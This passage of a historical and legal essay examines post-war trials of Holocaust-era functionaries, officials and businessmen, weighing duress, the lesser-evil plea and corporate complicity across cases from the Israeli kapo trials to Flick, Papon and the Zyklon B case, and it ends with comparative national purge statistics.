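The trial judges had tried to prevent such a result by holding that the law did not allow a defendant to sacrifice some Jews to save others. Yitzhak Olshan, the president of the Supreme Court, found no such limit in the law's wording. He gave the example of a Jewish Council that hands over a resistance fighter to stop the Germans from hanging hundreds of hostages. He found the idea painful, but thought the council would have a defence.

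Barenblat's acquittal, the best known under the Israeli law, was not strictly a ruling on duress, because nobody in the case relied on the rule about immediate death. Justice Moshe Landau gave coercion more weight in his opinion. The trial judges had thought that Barenblat should have resigned. Landau answered that resigning in front of the Germans might have got him killed, and that Barenblat had not known beforehand what his men would have to do; the Germans had recently gathered the Jews of a nearby town and then sent them all home. Landau also refused to hold it against Barenblat that he had joined the police to protect himself and his family, writing that criminal law was for "ordinary mortals with all their weaknesses".

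How far coercion excuses a functionary may depend partly on whether he was at fault for getting into the situation. Brot (2011) points out in *Julius Siegel* that a Jew in a ghetto could decline to become a policeman, although he made that choice under a constant threat of death. She cites the diary of Calel Perechodnik, who joined the ghetto police in Otwock in February 1941 because he expected a long war and wanted to escape the terror of the round-ups. In August 1942, trusting a promise that the Germans would spare policemen's families, he brought his wife and small daughter to the assembly square, and the Germans deported them to Treblinka. It would be unreasonable to say that he brought this on himself by joining in 1941, when hardly anyone could have foreseen it. Someone who joined in the autumn of 1942 would have known much more.

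### Guards who had been prisoners

Feodor Fedorenko was a Soviet prisoner of war whom the SS trained at Trawniki and sent to Treblinka as a guard. He moved to the United States in 1949 under a law for displaced persons, hid his service and later became a citizen. When the government tried to revoke his citizenship, a trial judge accepted that he had served involuntarily. In *Fedorenko v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether his service was voluntary. The displaced persons law excluded anyone who had helped the enemy persecute civilians. The next clause excluded people who had "voluntarily" helped enemy forces, so the majority concluded that Congress had deliberately omitted the word from the persecution clause.

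Justice Stevens objected in dissent that this reading would also exclude the Jewish prisoners who had worked in the camp to stay alive. The majority tried to avoid that result in a footnote. It reasoned that a prisoner who only cut women's hair before the Germans killed them had not assisted in persecution, while a guard with a uniform, a gun, wages and leave to visit a nearby village had. The line is sensible but hard to explain without considering coercion. The barber's work did help the killing run smoothly, so if he was not an accomplice, that is presumably because he was a prisoner with no real way to refuse.

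The court was deciding who could live in the United States, and a country may reasonably exclude people for conduct that would not justify imprisoning them. That distinction did little to protect Fedorenko, because the United States deported him to the Soviet Union, which tried him for treason and executed him in 1987.

John Demjanjuk had also been a Soviet prisoner of war and a Trawniki man. An Israeli court sentenced him to death as "Ivan the Terrible", a notorious guard at Treblinka. The Supreme Court acquitted him because new evidence cast doubt on whether he was Ivan, although it found evidence that he had been a guard elsewhere (International Crimes Database, *State of Israel v. Ivan (John) Demjanjuk*). In May 2011 a Munich court convicted him of helping to murder more than 28,000 people at Sobibor and sentenced him to five years. He died in 2012 before his appeal was decided, so the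 conviction never became final.

The Munich judges accepted that life in the prisoner-of-war camps had been terrible, but they held that Demjanjuk should have tried to escape from the guard service, as other Trawniki men had. Escape was dangerous, and a deserter could not be sure that partisans or the Soviet authorities would welcome him. But it was much more realistic for an armed guard with some freedom of movement than for the prisoners he guarded. The demand seems fair for a man who took part in mass murder over several months.

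Daniel Negusie's case raised the same issue in modern asylum law. The Eritrean authorities imprisoned him for refusing to fight against Ethiopia, and later made him work as a guard in a prison where inmates were severely abused. He sometimes broke the rules to help them, and later escaped to the United States. American law denies asylum to anyone who has assisted in persecution, and the immigration authorities rejected his claim because they assumed *Fedorenko* had ruled out coercion as an excuse. In *Negusie v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court held that *Fedorenko* did not settle the question, because it dealt with a different law that had a different purpose. The Court sent the question back to the immigration authorities.

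US immigration authorities have not given a stable answer on whether coercion excuses taking part in persecution. In 2018 the Board of Immigration Appeals recognised a narrow duress defence, with conditions close to the usual four, but found that Negusie did not meet them. Attorney General William Barr rejected the defence altogether in 2020, and his successor, Merrick Garland, suspended that ruling in 2021 while he reviewed it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the courts could still disagree with whatever position an attorney general takes.

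### Erdemović and the killing of innocents

The kapo trials attracted little attention abroad. Opinio Juris' *Ilana Singer on the Kapo Trials* (2013) introduces an article by Singer that compares them with recent international cases and recommends them as a source of law on duress. They could be useful for judging beatings and arrests done under threat, but they are less useful for killings because section 10 did not excuse murder. The main modern authority on killing under threat is a case from the Bosnian war.

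Dražen Erdemović was a young Bosnian Croat serving in the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995 his unit shot about 1,200 Muslim men from Srebrenica at a farm near Pilica. He said that he refused at first, and that his commander told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He estimated that he killed about 70 people. Much of what the tribunal knew about his part came from his confession. Later that day he and some others refused to shoot another 500 men in a nearby hall, and nobody killed them for it. By his account, a member of his unit shot and badly wounded him soon afterwards.

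Erdemović pleaded guilty before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which sentenced him to ten years. In October 1997 its appeals judges held by three votes to two that duress can't be a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. Two of the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, found that national laws differed too much to supply a rule, so they relied on the purpose of the laws of war, which is to protect people who can't defend themselves. They also worried that the leaders of a murderous organisation could free their men from liability by threatening them. A judge could instead show leniency to someone like Erdemović in sentencing. The appeals judges sent the case back to a trial chamber because Erdemović had not properly understood his plea. He pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and received five years.

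Antonio Cassese, one of the two dissenters, thought that the majority had invented an exception. He argued that international law recognised duress in general and no settled rule excluded killing, so a court should apply the usual conditions. He agreed that a man who takes an innocent life to save his own will hardly ever satisfy the condition of proportion. But the victims of a firing squad may die whatever one soldier does, in which case his refusal would save nobody and he would be killed too. Cassese did not think that the law should demand this sacrifice and treat anyone who failed to make it as a criminal. A lighter sentence does not answer this objection, because the soldier is still convicted.

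The difficulty with Cassese's argument is that every member of a large firing squad can make it. Each can truthfully say that the others would have carried on without him, even though the killing would have stopped if enough of them had refused. But hardly anyone can organise such a refusal at gunpoint, so this objection counts more against the organisation than against the individual soldier. Cassese seems to have the stronger case when a soldier really did face immediate death and could have saved nobody by accepting it. It is less clear whether Erdemović was in that position, given what happened when he refused later that day, and Cassese wanted a trial to find out.

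States moved closer to Cassese's view in 1998, when they adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court. The statute allows duress as a defence, even for killing, as long as the person acts reasonably and does not intend a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. The court has applied this strictly. Dominic Ongwen was about nine when the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted him, and he rose to become one of its commanders. The judges convicted him in 2021 and rejected his plea of duress, because they found that he was under no imminent threat when he committed his crimes and thought he could have escaped, as others had. But they took his abduction into account when they sentenced him to 25 years.

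### Levi's grey zone

In an essay in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), Levi called the area between the camps' masters and their most helpless victims the "grey zone". Prisoners there gained food or safety by doing part of the work of oppression. He did not think that suffering had made them innocent, and he distinguished between them. Those who swept floors or checked others for lice did hardly any harm, while Kapos who used violence freely were, in a phrase that Porat quotes, "rightful owners of a quota of guilt". But Levi wrote that he knew of "no human tribunal to which one could delegate the judgment" of their guilt.

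Primo Levi was most reluctant to judge the Special Squads, the mostly Jewish prisoners who had to empty the gas chambers and burn the bodies until the SS killed them too. He asked readers to imagine months of hunger and humiliation in a ghetto, the loss of their families one by one, days in a sealed railway wagon, and then arrival in a place that made no sense. Nobody can know how they would behave after that, or how long they would hold out. Levi concluded that no one, not even a survivor, had the authority to judge these men.

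The opposite argument rests on what some functionaries did when nobody was forcing them. The law professor Frank Tuerkheimer, who co-wrote a study of the kapo trials, argued that kapos could make choices even in a camp, and that those who chose brutality should not escape punishment just because they were prisoners too. His co-author, Michael Bazyler, thought Israel should never have passed the law, and the two could not agree on a conclusion. Porat read in the transcripts that some kapos had beaten inmates viciously with no German in sight and, like Tuerkheimer, questioned whether being a victim could permit that.

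Levi's reason for withholding judgment is strong when a court would blame someone for failing to refuse, because the judges can't know how hard refusing was. It is weaker when a functionary did more than anyone demanded of him. Judges don't have to know how they would have behaved in Auschwitz to find that a kapo kept beating a man after the guards had left. They would still have to ask whether he feared that another prisoner would report him, or would have lost his post for being too gentle. But these are questions about evidence, and fellow prisoners could answer some of them.

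Some of the judges were not complete outsiders, which complicates the objection that outsiders had no right to judge. Dori Deston and Porat's *A Survivor, a Legislator, and a Jurist* describes Joseph Lamm, who spent four weeks as a prisoner in Dachau in 1938, helped to enact the Israeli law and later judged a case under it. Four weeks in Dachau before the war were hardly the same as years in Auschwitz, but he knew more about the camps than most lawyers. Cohn came to agree with Levi. He had filed dozens of indictments under the law as attorney general and then sat on Barenblat's appeal, but he later said that people who had not lived through the Holocaust had no right to try those who had.

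After the war, survivors in the camps for displaced persons set up honour courts, which could condemn or ostracise a person but not send him to prison. Some members of the Israeli parliament wanted a similar body, but the majority preferred criminal penalties. An honour court would have suited much of the grey zone better, since it could recognise that a man had done wrong without treating him like an SS guard.

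Judges who had shared the defendant's experience were sometimes harsher, though. Brot recounts the case of Michael Weichert, a theatre director who ran a Jewish welfare organisation in Kraków under German supervision. A Polish court acquitted him because it found no clear intention to harm the state or any individual. A court of the Central Committee of Polish Jews then convicted him. By her account, it considered him a collaborator simply because he had not fought the Germans.

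## When did keeping an office or a factory running become a crime?

Michael Weichert could run his welfare organisation in Kraków only by dealing with the Germans. Officials and managers all over occupied Europe made similar bargains, usually in much less danger. Nobody had forced them at gunpoint, so they relied on the lesser-evil plea that something worse would have happened if they had left.

A court can't dismiss the plea outright, because it is sometimes true. Somebody had to keep the water clean and the bakeries supplied with flour. But the plea depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and the defendant has a strong reason to guess in his own favour.

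### Pétain's shield

The most famous version of this defence came from Marshal Pétain. At his trial in the summer of 1945, he read a statement claiming he had used his power as a shield to protect the French people, then largely refused to answer questions. His lawyers added that de Gaulle had been the sword. In *The Paxton Revolution*, a lecture on how the French remembered the occupation, Horne notes that Pierre Laval, Pétain's head of government, used the same defence. The High Court sentenced Pétain to death but, because he was 89, asked that he not be executed. De Gaulle commuted the sentence to life imprisonment.

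Many people outside the court found the shield argument more convincing. In a 1966 poll that Horne cites, 51 percent of respondents thought Pétain had done some good, and 17 percent thought he had done some harm.

The American historian Robert Paxton attacked the idea in *Vichy France* (1972). Earlier accounts had relied heavily on what Vichy's own people said after the war. Paxton also had the German archives that the Allies had captured, as he explains in the National WWII Museum's *Confronting the Histories of Vichy and European Fascism*. He could therefore compare what Vichy claimed to have resisted with what it had offered. He found that Vichy had sought collaboration more eagerly than Germany had, because it needed German tolerance for its plans to remake France.

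Paxton then argued that having a French government weakened France's position. Vichy wanted to look sovereign, so it made concessions to keep its authority. Paxton wrote that a German governor would have made many French people suffer, but "in the end he might have gotten less."

The arrests of 1942 show how this could happen. The Germans had too few policemen in France to round up Jews on a large scale. Vichy's police chief, René Bousquet, wanted the French police to remain under French command, and he agreed that they would arrest foreign Jews themselves. French police arrested some 13,000 people in and around Paris in two days that July. In August they began handing over Jews from the southern zone, which the German army had not occupied, so it is hard to see Vichy as a shield against the Germans.

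### What the death rates can show

Vichy's defenders can still point out that most Jews in France survived. In a 2014 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, the historian and rabbi Alain Michel argued that Vichy was antisemitic and an accomplice to murder, but had also tried to limit the deportations and partly succeeded. He thought this mainly helped Jews with French citizenship.

Paxton accepted that Vichy had tried to have foreign Jews deported first and had refused to introduce the yellow star in the unoccupied zone. But he replied that Vichy's own laws of 1940 and 1941 had applied to French Jews as well. By driving them out of their jobs, registering their addresses with the police and later stamping their identity cards, Vichy had made them easier to catch. About a third of the 76,000 Jews deported from France were French citizens.

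Both sides can cite a comparison with neighbouring countries. The figures below are rounded because historians don't know exactly how many Jews lived in each country when the deportations began.

| Country | Who governed | Share of Jews killed |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A German civil commissioner, with Dutch officials under him | About three quarters |
| Belgium | A German military administration, with Belgian officials under it | About two fifths |
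| France | The Vichy government, alongside a German military administration | About a quarter |
| Denmark | The Danish government until August 1943, then senior officials | About one in a hundred |

At first, these figures seem to support the shield argument, since the two countries that kept a government lost a smaller share of their Jews than the two that didn't. The Dutch figure also fits poorly with Paxton's remark about a German governor, because the Netherlands had one and lost a far larger share of its Jews. The remark probably applies better to money and labour than to deportation.

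But with only four countries, there are more possible explanations than cases. France is large, with mountains, remote villages and borders with Spain and Switzerland. Italian troops also occupied part of the south-east and protected Jews there until September 1943. The Netherlands is small, flat and crowded. Denmark had fewer than 8,000 Jews, Sweden was a short boat trip away and willing to take them, and the Germans did not attempt a round-up until October 1943. By then the Danish government had stopped working with the Germans. Its earlier cooperation may have delayed the round-up, but ordinary Danes, including fishermen, carried out the rescue.

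The French average also combines two groups with very different deportation rates. Based on Paxton's figure and rough population estimates, about one in eight Jews with French citizenship was deported, compared with nearly two in five foreign Jews. In Belgium, where more than nine tenths of the Jews were foreigners, the overall rate was close to the rate for foreign Jews in France. This suggests that whatever protection there was in France went mostly to citizens, as Michel argues. It doesn't show that Vichy provided that protection, because citizens also spoke French well, knew more people who could hide them and were less likely to be in an internment camp when deportations began.

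Comparisons within a country are somewhat better because more of the circumstances are the same. In Belgium, the mayors of greater Brussels refused to distribute the yellow star in 1942, while the Antwerp authorities distributed it and Antwerp policemen took part in round-ups that August. About two thirds of Antwerp's Jews died, compared with a little over a third in Brussels. The police can't account for the whole difference, because Antwerp also had a stronger antisemitic movement and a more concentrated Jewish population. But both cities were under the same German administration, and the gap is what one would expect if local cooperation made the Germans' work easier.

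None of these figures can settle an individual case. A court cannot tell from a national survival rate whether a particular prefect saved anyone. A high survival rate also does not excuse the deaths that an official did cause, since the people he handed over gained nothing from the survival of others.

### Knut Rød and Maurice Papon

Knut Rød was a Norwegian police lawyer who joined Quisling's party in January 1941 and ran the Oslo section of the new state police. On 25 November 1942 he had about a day to organise the arrest of the Jewish women, children, old people and patients in and around the city. The police had arrested most of the men a month earlier. He formed a hundred squads, gave each a list of addresses and requisitioned a hundred taxis. The next day 532 people left for Auschwitz on the cargo ship *Donau*, and fewer than ten of them survived the war.

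Hardly anyone disputed these facts at his trial. Rød said in his defence that refusing would have led to his own arrest, that he had done only technical police work and done it humanely, and that the Germans would have carried out the operation more brutally if the Norwegian police had not. He also said that he had been secretly helping the resistance and that refusing would have exposed him. In February 1946 the court acquitted him over the objection of its professional judge, Johan Munthe Cappelen. A second court acquitted him unanimously in April 1948, ruling that the arrests had been necessary for his much more important resistance work. Rød then sued to get his job back, and in 1950 he returned to the Oslo police.

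Rød probably did pass information to the resistance. But there is no credible evidence that he used his position to warn the Jews, and the resistance learned of the deportation only late the evening before. Cappelen saw nothing in Rød's resistance work important enough to justify a leading part in the arrests. Cappelen seems plainly right. A spy may have to do some harm to keep his cover, but it is hard to imagine what information could have justified the loss of more than 500 lives, and nobody at either trial showed that Rød had any.

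In 2007 Georg Fr. Rieber-Mohn, a judge of Norway's Supreme Court, defended the verdict on narrow legal grounds. The main charge was helping the enemy under § 86 of the penal code, so the court had to decide whether Rød's conduct as a whole had helped or harmed Germany. Even if this reading is correct, it shows a serious defect in using treason law for such a case. Because treason is an offence against the state, a court can weigh the murder of one group of citizens against services to the nation and find in the defendant's favour. A kidnapping charge would have directed attention to the people in the taxis. The first trial had included one, but the retrial did not.

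Maurice Papon faced a charge that fit his conduct, but only after half a century. From 1942 to 1944 he was secretary-general of the prefecture in Bordeaux. His responsibilities included the office for Jewish affairs, and he signed papers for arrests and for transfers to the camp at Drancy, outside Paris. After the war he became police chief of Paris and then a government minister. His past became public in 1981. He asked a panel of former resisters to judge him, and they accepted that he had helped the Resistance but thought he should have resigned in July 1942.

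His trial began in October 1997, when he was 87. He said that he had stayed to soften German measures and had taken names off the lists. Like many officials, he presented himself as a link in a chain with little power of his own. His lack of enthusiasm for Nazism was no defence, because France's highest criminal court had ruled earlier that year that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the ideology behind them. In April 1998 the jury convicted him of complicity in unlawful arrests and detentions but acquitted him of complicity in murder, and the court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

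The split verdict presumably reflects doubt about what Papon knew. A prefecture official in 1942 knew that the people on his lists were losing their liberty and that the Germans were taking them away in terrible conditions, but it is less certain that he knew the Germans would kill them. The jury's distinction is fair, and it allowed for his subordinate position without treating it as an excuse. In 2002 France's highest administrative court ordered the state to pay half of the damages Papon owed the civil parties, because the administration was partly responsible for the wrongdoing.

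### Arendt's objection

In her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), the philosopher Hannah Arendt objected in principle to the lesser-evil plea. She wrote that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they have chosen an evil. She also thought that regimes deliberately used the argument to condition officials to accept wrongdoing. The measures against the Jews came gradually, and people accepted each one, arguing that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

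Her objection concerns the official's reasoning as well as his personal innocence. If he compares each new order only with something worse, he will find a reason to accept every order in the series. A registrar lists the Jews in his town, later marks their identity cards, and then supplies their addresses, each time because a German would do it more harshly. He never has to compare what he is doing now with where he started.

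Arendt also thought that even a dictatorship depends on the support of the people who carry out its orders. Norway provides some evidence for this. In 1942 Quisling tried to force teachers into a party-run association, and most refused in writing. The authorities arrested about a thousand and sent several hundred to forced labour in the far north, but they could not run the schools without teachers and gave up the plan. A single teacher who resigned quietly would have achieved much less.

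The best answer to her is that refusal also has victims if the person who takes over is worse. Hans Calmeyer was a German lawyer in the occupation administration in The Hague who decided whether people of doubtful ancestry counted as Jews. He accepted large numbers of invented family histories and forged papers, which kept some 3,000 people off the deportation lists. He also rejected other applications, partly because approving everything would have lost him the post, and many of the people he rejected died. Had he resigned in 1942, he would have been less complicit, but the 3,000 would probably have been worse off.

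However, an official could be convicted even if he was right that his successor would be worse, as another German case shows. Franz Schlegelberger ran the Reich justice ministry in 1941 and 1942, and he told an American tribunal after the war that he had stayed to keep worse men out. The courts did become even more brutal under his successor. The tribunal accepted that Schlegelberger "loathed the evil that he did", as the website Famous Trials recounts, but convicted him because he had lent the regime his good name by staying in office and had signed criminal orders. In one case, a court had given a Jewish man a prison term for hoarding eggs. Hitler wanted the man dead, and Schlegelberger had him handed over to the Gestapo.

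Calmeyer could point to people who were alive because he held the post rather than someone else, while Schlegelberger could mostly point to a general decline after he left. A court can investigate this difference by asking whom the official saved, what he risked to do it, and whether he refused any orders. Israel's 1950 law had similarly required that a defendant actually avert the greater harm, as well as intend to. This test is hard on an official who sincerely tried and failed, and a lighter sentence would be fair to him. But the test would exclude Rød, who could name no Jew he had protected, and it would leave Pétain with a few refusals to set against a great deal of help to the Germans.

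Arendt would probably reply that nobody can know in advance whether they will be a Calmeyer. That is a good reason to decide early which orders to refuse, before obeying one makes the next seem minor.

### The Galopin doctrine

Businessmen could also argue that keeping their factories running was the lesser evil. Belgium could not feed itself in 1940 and normally paid for imported grain with industrial exports. In the First World War many of its factories had closed, and the Germans had stripped machinery from them and deported unemployed workers to Germany. Before the ministers left the country in May 1940, they asked a small group of financiers to look after its economic interests. The group's leading figure was Alexandre Galopin, governor of the Société Générale, a holding company that controlled much of Belgian industry.

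Under what became known as the Galopin doctrine, firms should keep working to feed the population and preserve jobs, but should not make arms or ammunition or seek unusual profits. Galopin also chaired the rifle maker FN, whose management declined to reopen for the Germans. The Germans took over the plant and ran it themselves.

The ban on weapons was easy to apply to a rifle but much harder to apply to coal or steel. The manager of a Belgian steel mill could not know whether his plate would end up in a bridge or a tank, and every ton he supplied for civilian use freed another ton for German weapons. The doctrine's two main benefits also shrank. Exports brought in less food than Galopin had hoped, and from late 1942 the Germans deported workers anyway. His original decision still seems defensible given what he knew in the summer of 1940, but by 1943 a manager needed better reasons to keep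 producing. Galopin never had to give any, because Belgian collaborationists murdered him at his home in February 1944.

His approach had an obvious legal problem. Article 115 of the penal code punished supplying the enemy and, read literally, could cover almost every large firm in the country. Conway (1997) reports in *Justice in Post-War Belgium* that prosecutors had opened a vast number of files on economic collaboration by the spring of 1945. Industrialists argued that keeping production going had been patriotic because it provided work and saved Belgium from starvation. Many workers believed that their employers had grown rich while they themselves went hungry.

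In May 1945 Achille Van Acker's government issued a decree-law that redefined the offence, specifying which kinds of wartime business were punishable and exempting people who had tried to resist German demands. It also stated that investigations should not hinder the restarting of industry and farming. Conway thinks the wording was meant to confine prosecutions to adventurers who had worked wholeheartedly for the Nazi cause. Much to Van Acker's annoyance, the military prosecutors kept the power to interpret the law, but very few major industrialists had to answer for their actions.

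The crime had to be defined somewhat more narrowly, because a definition that includes every steelworks lets prosecutors freely choose whom to punish. But the clause about restarting industry is a problem because, unlike a manager's resistance to German orders, the country's need for his factory has no bearing on his guilt. The clause also helps owners of large factories much more than owners of small ones.

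### Renault and the Danish contractors

France made an example of Louis Renault, whose factories had supplied the German army with thousands of lorries. The authorities arrested him in September 1944 for trading with the enemy, and he died a month later, before any trial. In January 1945 de Gaulle's government confiscated his shares by ordinance and turned the company into a state enterprise.

Historians still argue about how willing Renault was. Some stress that he agreed to tank repairs in 1940, which fits the claim that he had volunteered for tank work. His family and other defenders say that the Germans controlled the plant and that he was trying to keep them from moving the machines and workers to Germany. A trial might have settled at least part of this. The ordinance instead treated him as guilty and punished his heirs, while other French carmakers that had also delivered vehicles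 to the Germans stayed in private hands. His grandchildren unsuccessfully challenged the confiscation in court in 2011. The state may have had good economic reasons to own a car company, but those reasons would have justified buying Renault rather than confiscating it.

Punishing firms for German work was harder to justify in Denmark, because the government had encouraged them to take it. Within weeks of the invasion, the authorities were urging contractors to help build up the airfield at Aalborg for the German air force. Parliament could hardly make all such work a crime afterwards, so the purge law punished business cooperation only where it had been improper. The courts judged this much as Norway's did, by whether a firm had sought more German work than it had to. Denmark also made firms give up excessive earnings from German orders.

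Confiscating profits is an attractive remedy for the large middle group of firms because it doesn't require proof of what an owner believed, and it removes the reward for being more obliging than a competitor. But a contractor who used forced labourers and made no profit would lose nothing.

### Flick's freight cars

In two trials of German businessmen, the judges had to decide when ordinary business became a crime, and they gave clearer tests than most of the purge courts did. The defendants had served their own government, so they were not collaborators, and the courts tried them under the laws of war rather than for treason.

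Friedrich Flick owned one of the largest steel and coal groups in Germany. In 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried him and five of his managers, in part for using foreign forced labourers, concentration camp inmates and prisoners of war. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), the judges reasoned that the state allocated the labourers and that refusing them would have been futile and dangerous, since the authorities could treat refusal as sabotage. The judges therefore allowed a defence of necessity, on conditions much like those for duress, and acquitted four of the managers on the forced-labour charge.

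Bernhard Weiss and Flick lost the defence over one transaction. With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss had obtained a larger production quota of freight cars for one of the group's plants and had helped to secure a large number of Russian prisoners to build them. The plant management had initiated this without any government request because it wanted to run the factory as near to capacity as possible. According to the transcript in the Mazal Library, the tribunal that tried the directors of the chemical company I.G. Farben the following year also attributed the convictions to Weiss actively seeking work beyond the government's quota.

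Weiss received two and a half years. Flick received seven, but the tribunal had also convicted him of exploiting a seized French steel plant and of giving money to the SS. Flick and another manager, Otto Steinbrinck, belonged to a circle of about forty businessmen and officials around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. About half the members gave money every year. Flick called his membership a kind of insurance. The judges saw no compulsion in it, noting that some members had left the circle and were still alive.

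The test of initiative is sensible, and a court can often apply it from the paperwork. Someone who asked for more prisoners can hardly claim that they were forced on him. But the judges were too generous to the four managers. They treated the general terror of the Nazi state as a "clear and present danger" to each of them, without evidence that anyone had threatened them in particular. General terror would not normally be enough for duress, and a steel executive would also have had to explain why his own safety outweighed the lives of the labourers.

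In 1948 another American tribunal was stricter with the directors of the arms manufacturer Krupp. Its members would not excuse a man for using slave labour merely to keep his property or position, and they thought the Krupp directors had wanted the labour anyway. The Krupp volume in the Mazal Library describes Flick's conviction as an exception to the earlier tribunal's holding on necessity. The earlier tribunal should have accepted necessity as an excuse only in exceptional cases.

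### The gas for Auschwitz

A firm can also do enormous harm without changing its usual business. Bruno Tesch owned a pest-control company in Hamburg that arranged sales of Zyklon B, a prussic acid product for killing lice and other vermin. Armies and camps had a legitimate use for it, but the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying the gas knowing that it would be used to murder people.

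According to the law report *The Zyklon B Case*, the judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they had to be sure of three facts: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused had known what it was for. Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if the seller knew something about its other use. The convictions suggest that the court rejected this argument, although it gave no reasons.

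The evidence that Tesch knew was fairly good but not overwhelming. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in 1942 he had read a travel report in which Tesch described meeting army leaders. According to the report, they wanted to kill Jews with prussic acid, and Tesch offered to train SS men to do it. Sehm said he copied the details but burned his note on a friend's advice. A stenographer remembered a report that mentioned using the gas on people, but she did not recall any such meeting. Another said that Tesch had told her about the gassings and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it. Nobody produced the report, and his lawyer asked why a careful man would leave a state secret in an open file.

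The prosecution also relied on the size of the deliveries, which it put at nearly two tons a month for Auschwitz by early 1944. This evidence was weaker than it sounds because, as Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out, killing insects takes far more gas than killing people, so the murders would have added little to the total.

The case against Weinbacher depended almost entirely on his position. He ran the company for some 200 days a year while Tesch travelled, and Tesch's statement in The National Archives confirms that all incoming orders went through Weinbacher. He earned a commission on profits and could read the travel reports. But no witness had discussed the killings with him, and the judge advocate told the court that there was no direct evidence of what he knew. The court convicted him along with Tesch, and both men were hanged. Weinbacher may well have known, but hanging him on an inference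 from his job description went too far, especially since other deputy managers don't read everything in their files either.

Drosihn's defence was that he inspected delousing chambers and advised on technical matters, and his colleagues agreed that he had nothing to do with sales. The judge advocate asked whether he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz. If he could not, nothing he knew about the use of the gas could make him guilty. The court acquitted him.

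This test of influence protects people like Sehm, who apparently learned about the murders and could not have stopped any of the gas from being delivered. It seems less suitable for Drosihn. He told the court that he had never instructed the SS, but according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), which produces teaching material on the Hamburg camp, he himself had given courses for the SS and the army. Training people to handle a poison helps them even if somebody else sells it. The charge covered only supply, so the court may never have had to consider this. After his acquittal, Drosihn returned to the firm as a partner.

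The Farben judges applied both tests to men much further removed from the camps. Three of Farben's directors also sat on the board of Degesch, which controlled the distribution of Zyklon B. According to the judgment in the Mazal Library, the board met infrequently, and the evidence did not show that these men had any persuasive influence on Degesch's management or any significant knowledge of how customers used the product. The acquittals on this charge are reasonable if the board was that passive, but they also reward directors for not asking questions. A court ought to consider whether a director deliberately avoided finding out.

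### Routine work

These cases support a fairly simple rule. Keeping ordinary services or production going under an occupier was not in itself a crime, even when the occupier benefited. A person became liable if he sought more of the occupier's business than he was forced to take, or if he knew his work served a grave crime against people and had some power to withhold that work. In principle, the protection for ordinary work did not cover making weapons for the enemy, but courts were more lenient when a firm had made them under orders.

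The rule does not protect a job just because it is routine for the person doing it. Papon's signatures were ordinary office work, and so was much of what Rød did with his lists and taxis. But the work itself deprived innocent people of their liberty, so each man was responsible for it whether or not he showed extra zeal. An engineer at a power station that supplied both a hospital and a German barracks was in a very different position, because generating electricity did not in itself deprive anyone of liberty.

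Courts were sometimes more lenient than the rule and sometimes harsher. Rød knew whom he was arresting and controlled the operation, but he went free because the judges counted his services to the resistance in his favour. Renault lost his company although nobody had established what he had sought and what the Germans had imposed. In the Flick trial, four managers who had used forced labourers were acquitted of that charge because the court accepted that they had been in danger, without requiring proof in each man's case.

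The requirement of influence is also hard to apply to people whom the occupier could easily replace. In October 1942 a French engine driver, Léon Bronchart, refused to take out a train of prisoners at Montauban. The railway found another driver and gave Bronchart a minor penalty. Under the test in the Zyklon B case, he would have committed no crime by driving the train, because he had no power to prevent the transport. French prosecutors did leave ordinary train crews alone, which was probably right for men who could only have delayed a train by an hour. But Bronchart's small penalty suggests that other drivers could also have refused, and if enough of them had, the railway would have run out of replacements.

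## Did the punishments match the guilt?

French prosecutors left ordinary train crews alone, so the men who drove the deportation trains rarely appear in counts of convicted collaborators, while Norwegians who had only paid their party dues do. National totals depend on what each country chose to punish as well as on what its people had done, so they are poor evidence of how much collaboration there was. They are more useful for comparing how widely and how harshly countries punished it.

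### The totals

Each cell gives a number of people and then, in brackets, the rate per 100,000 inhabitants.

| Country (population in 1945) | Investigated | Convicted | Imprisoned | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (3.1 million) | about 93,000 (3,000) | 46,085 (1,490) | about 18,000 (580) | 25 (0.8) |
| Denmark (4.0 million) | about 40,000 (1,000) | 13,521 (340) | about 12,400 (310) | 46 (1.2) |
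| Netherlands (9.3 million) | about 425,000 (4,570) | about 64,000 (690) | about 51,000 (550) | about 40 (0.4) |
| Belgium (8.3 million) | 405,067 (4,880) | about 53,000 (640) | about 48,000 (580) | 242 (2.9) |
| France (40 million) | about 311,000 (780) | about 95,000 (240) | about 38,000 (95) | about 1,500 (3.8) |

The Norwegian conviction rate, for example, works out like this:

$$\frac{46{,}085}{3{,}100{,}000}\times 100{,}000\approx 1{,}487$$

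According to *The Penalty of ‘Loss of Civil Rights’ during the Norwegian Treason Trials*, Norway investigated 3.2 percent of its population. The table has 3 percent, but dividing by the smaller prewar population gives 3.2 percent.

The columns don't mean quite the same thing in every country:

- Norway's convictions include everyone who accepted a *forelegg* instead of a trial, because Statistisk Sentralbyrå counted these together with judgments.
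- Denmark's first figure is the number of people detained after the liberation, as given in the Danish publication *Munkiana 2*. The convictions come from the official statistics, Det Statistiske Departement's *Retsopgøret med landssvigerne* (1958). The prison figure is an estimate that leaves out people convicted only of profiteering, some of whom may have escaped with a fine.
- The Dutch figure for investigations is the number of people with a file in the national collaboration archive. The executions include a few Germans.
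- Belgian prosecutors opened 405,067 files but took only 57,254 people to court, about one in seven.
- More than half of the French convictions led to national degradation without prison. The execution figure includes those ordered by military courts, which are less certain than the rest.

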